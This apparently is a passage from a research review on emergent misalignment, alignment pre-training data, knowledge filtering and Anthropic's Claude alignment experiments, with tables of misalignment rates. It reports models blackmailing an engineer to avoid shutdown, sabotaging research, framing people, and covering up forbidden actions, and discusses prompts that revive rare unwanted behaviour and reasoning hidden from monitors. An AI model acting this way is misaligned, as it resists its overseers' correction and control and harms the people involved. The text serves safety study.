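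*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and the assistant's identity. Increasing a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rate of misaligned answers close to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

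Nadaf looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning. He had the model process identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarized these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008.

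He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing this subspace from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona direction to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains also increased broad misalignment. This fits the inference explanation, since bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence about its author than bad advice on one.

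Other results from the same experiments are less favourable to that explanation. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the zero result doesn't show that broad misalignment can be separated from the training task. Nadaf's models also failed to reproduce the contrast that Betley and others had found. They gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than educational code did, but ordinary chat data pushed it even more strongly. Because the model had already been instruction-tuned, the experiments can't show that pre-training created the subspace.

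The fine-tuned models don't all behave like the same villainous character either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A defender of the persona explanation could say that the second group had adopted a different character, perhaps a deceitful or deluded one. But if every pattern of behaviour counts as a persona, the explanation makes no predictions that could prove it wrong.

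### Adding and removing text about AI

Finding villains in the text that activates a feature doesn't prove that this text caused the behaviour. Testing this directly requires changing the pre-training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of pre-training documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

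The test questions described a situation, told the model it was an AI assistant and offered two actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

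| Pre-training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, adding good examples cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of eight, while filtering cut them by a factor of slightly less than two. The result on the textbook questions makes it unlikely that the model had only memorized answers to particular scenarios.

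All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents late also worked. A model that saw about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of base-model training, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

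One result contradicts the simplest version of the reweighting account, in which a behaviour with more weight before post-training also has more weight afterwards. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. In a mixture model, this would mean that the extra documents changed the components as well as their weights. When they added such documents late in training, however, the increase in misalignment persisted through post-training.

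The experiment has other limits. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure variation between runs. The ordinary model already chose the aligned action 55% of the time on the article questions. The experiment therefore shows that pre-training text can change the balance between behaviours a model already has, but it doesn't test whether this works when the desired behaviour is extremely rare. The added documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrow bad data.

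### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works better for facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without documents related to dangerous uses of biology, keeping the model size and amount of text the same. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. They tested the models on harmless questions about related biology, and the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

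The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard quickly failed even when the further training used unrelated encyclopedia articles, which restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge. A determined group with suitable text could train for longer, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, but collecting that text may be the main obstacle.

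Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A safeguard added after pre-training helped, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with such prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite studies in which models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Tice and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since models trained without discussion of AI still had a misalignment rate of 31% on the article questions.

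One likely explanation for the difference is that a technical ability requires more information than a willingness to deceive. Suppose a useful technical answer depends on 30 facts, and a model without them has a one-in-four chance of guessing each. It would guess all 30 correctly about once in 10¹⁸ attempts (4³⁰). Restoring the ability means supplying all the facts again, because knowing some of them does little to reveal the others. A willingness to deceive may need only one change, such as which character the model imitates. Ordinary fiction and history contain plenty of deception, so filtering it out would also remove much of human culture.

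The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that alignment adds only a small amount of information to a model. If so, a small amount of further training can undo the alignment.

### Which alignment training carries over

A developer can train a model on only a small share of the situations it will face. Its behaviour elsewhere depends partly on what the examples leave undecided. Suppose a base model contains these three behaviours, and alignment training consists entirely of chats in which the assistant acts well:

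| Behaviour | Weight before training | Weight after many chats |
|---|---|---|
| Acts well everywhere | 20% | 25% |
| Acts well in chats, ruthlessly when given tools | 60% | 75% |
| Acts ruthlessly everywhere | 20% | almost 0% |

The wanted behaviour starts with a weight of 20%, which is excellent coverage, but the model still acts ruthlessly with tools 75% of the time. The two remaining behaviours fit the chats equally well, so the odds of the wanted behaviour against the ruthless one stay at 1 to 3, and more chats can't change them. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation describe the same problem, in which two classifiers agree on every source input but disagree on the target.

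The developer can change the outcome by adding examples that favour the first behaviour or by changing the starting weights. Eight examples that are each three times as likely under the first behaviour as under the second would raise the odds from 1:3 to about 2,200:1. If pre-training text had reversed the 20% and 60%, the same chats would have left the model acting well everywhere 75% of the time.

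Anthropic used both approaches in experiments with its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment data consisted of chats without tools, while the dilemmas required the model to act with tools. The researchers concluded that the model was mostly falling back on expectations from pre-training about how an AI in a dramatic story would behave. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which supports this conclusion.

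They first trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the test. They then tried a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These are the average rates of harmful action on three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
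| Similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about 1/28 as many tokens. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated alignment assessment, whereas training on the dilemmas had little effect outside the situations they covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on these dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

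The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct actions. In the three-behaviour example, a model that acts well only in chats wouldn't necessarily explain why deception is wrong in general, so an explanation distinguishes the behaviours better than another harmless action does. This is an interpretation, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

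The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations directly. Before chat training, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, but the researchers don't claim it would survive reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. In related work from May 2026, Anthropic reports that a model generalizes better from alignment training if it first learns the content of its specification.

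These successes involved older Claude models and methods that the researchers selected after many attempts. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less optimistic. It reported that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The two accounts are consistent if good generalization is possible but developers can't yet reliably predict which data will produce it.

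### Unwanted behaviour that remains possible

Even successful reweighting never removes a behaviour completely. The best policy under a KL penalty only multiplies the base model's probabilities by positive factors, so any response that was possible before training remains possible.

For example, suppose a base model gives unwanted responses 10% of the time, and their reward is 1 lower than that of other responses. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the best policy produces them about 5 times in a million, or about 5,000 times in a billion conversations. That rate may be acceptable if the unwanted responses are rude answers, but not if they come from a system with access to a bank's computers.

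The average also hides differences between prompts. Suppose a model updates by Bayes' rule, and each passage in a prompt is three times as likely under the unwanted behaviour as under the rest of the mixture. Twelve passages would then raise the behaviour's probability from 5 in a million to above one half. If training had reduced the starting probability to one in a trillion, it would take 26 passages, so making the behaviour 5 million times rarer only about doubles the number of passages needed to bring it back.

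Dubiński and others found a similar weakness in real models. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, they tested several remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless data into the training set and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. The treated models looked aligned on general tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original bad training data.

A positive probability of an unwanted response doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. A softmax model gives some probability to every possible response, including many that are too unlikely ever to appear in practice. The calculation with 12 passages assumes that training leaves the components unchanged and that the user can supply as much persuasive text as needed. In practice, training can change the components, and a developer can include manipulative prompts in the training data so that the model learns to resist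 them. Developers can also limit prompt length, screen inputs and outputs, and restrict what a model can do without approval. Some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, although this doesn't help when a prompt has already made the unwanted response likely.

It is most useful to know how often a system misbehaves on the prompts it will receive in use, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Tests can estimate this only roughly. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

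Developers therefore also need to detect unwanted behaviour while a model is in use. One method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is now developing ways to monitor a model's internal activations instead.
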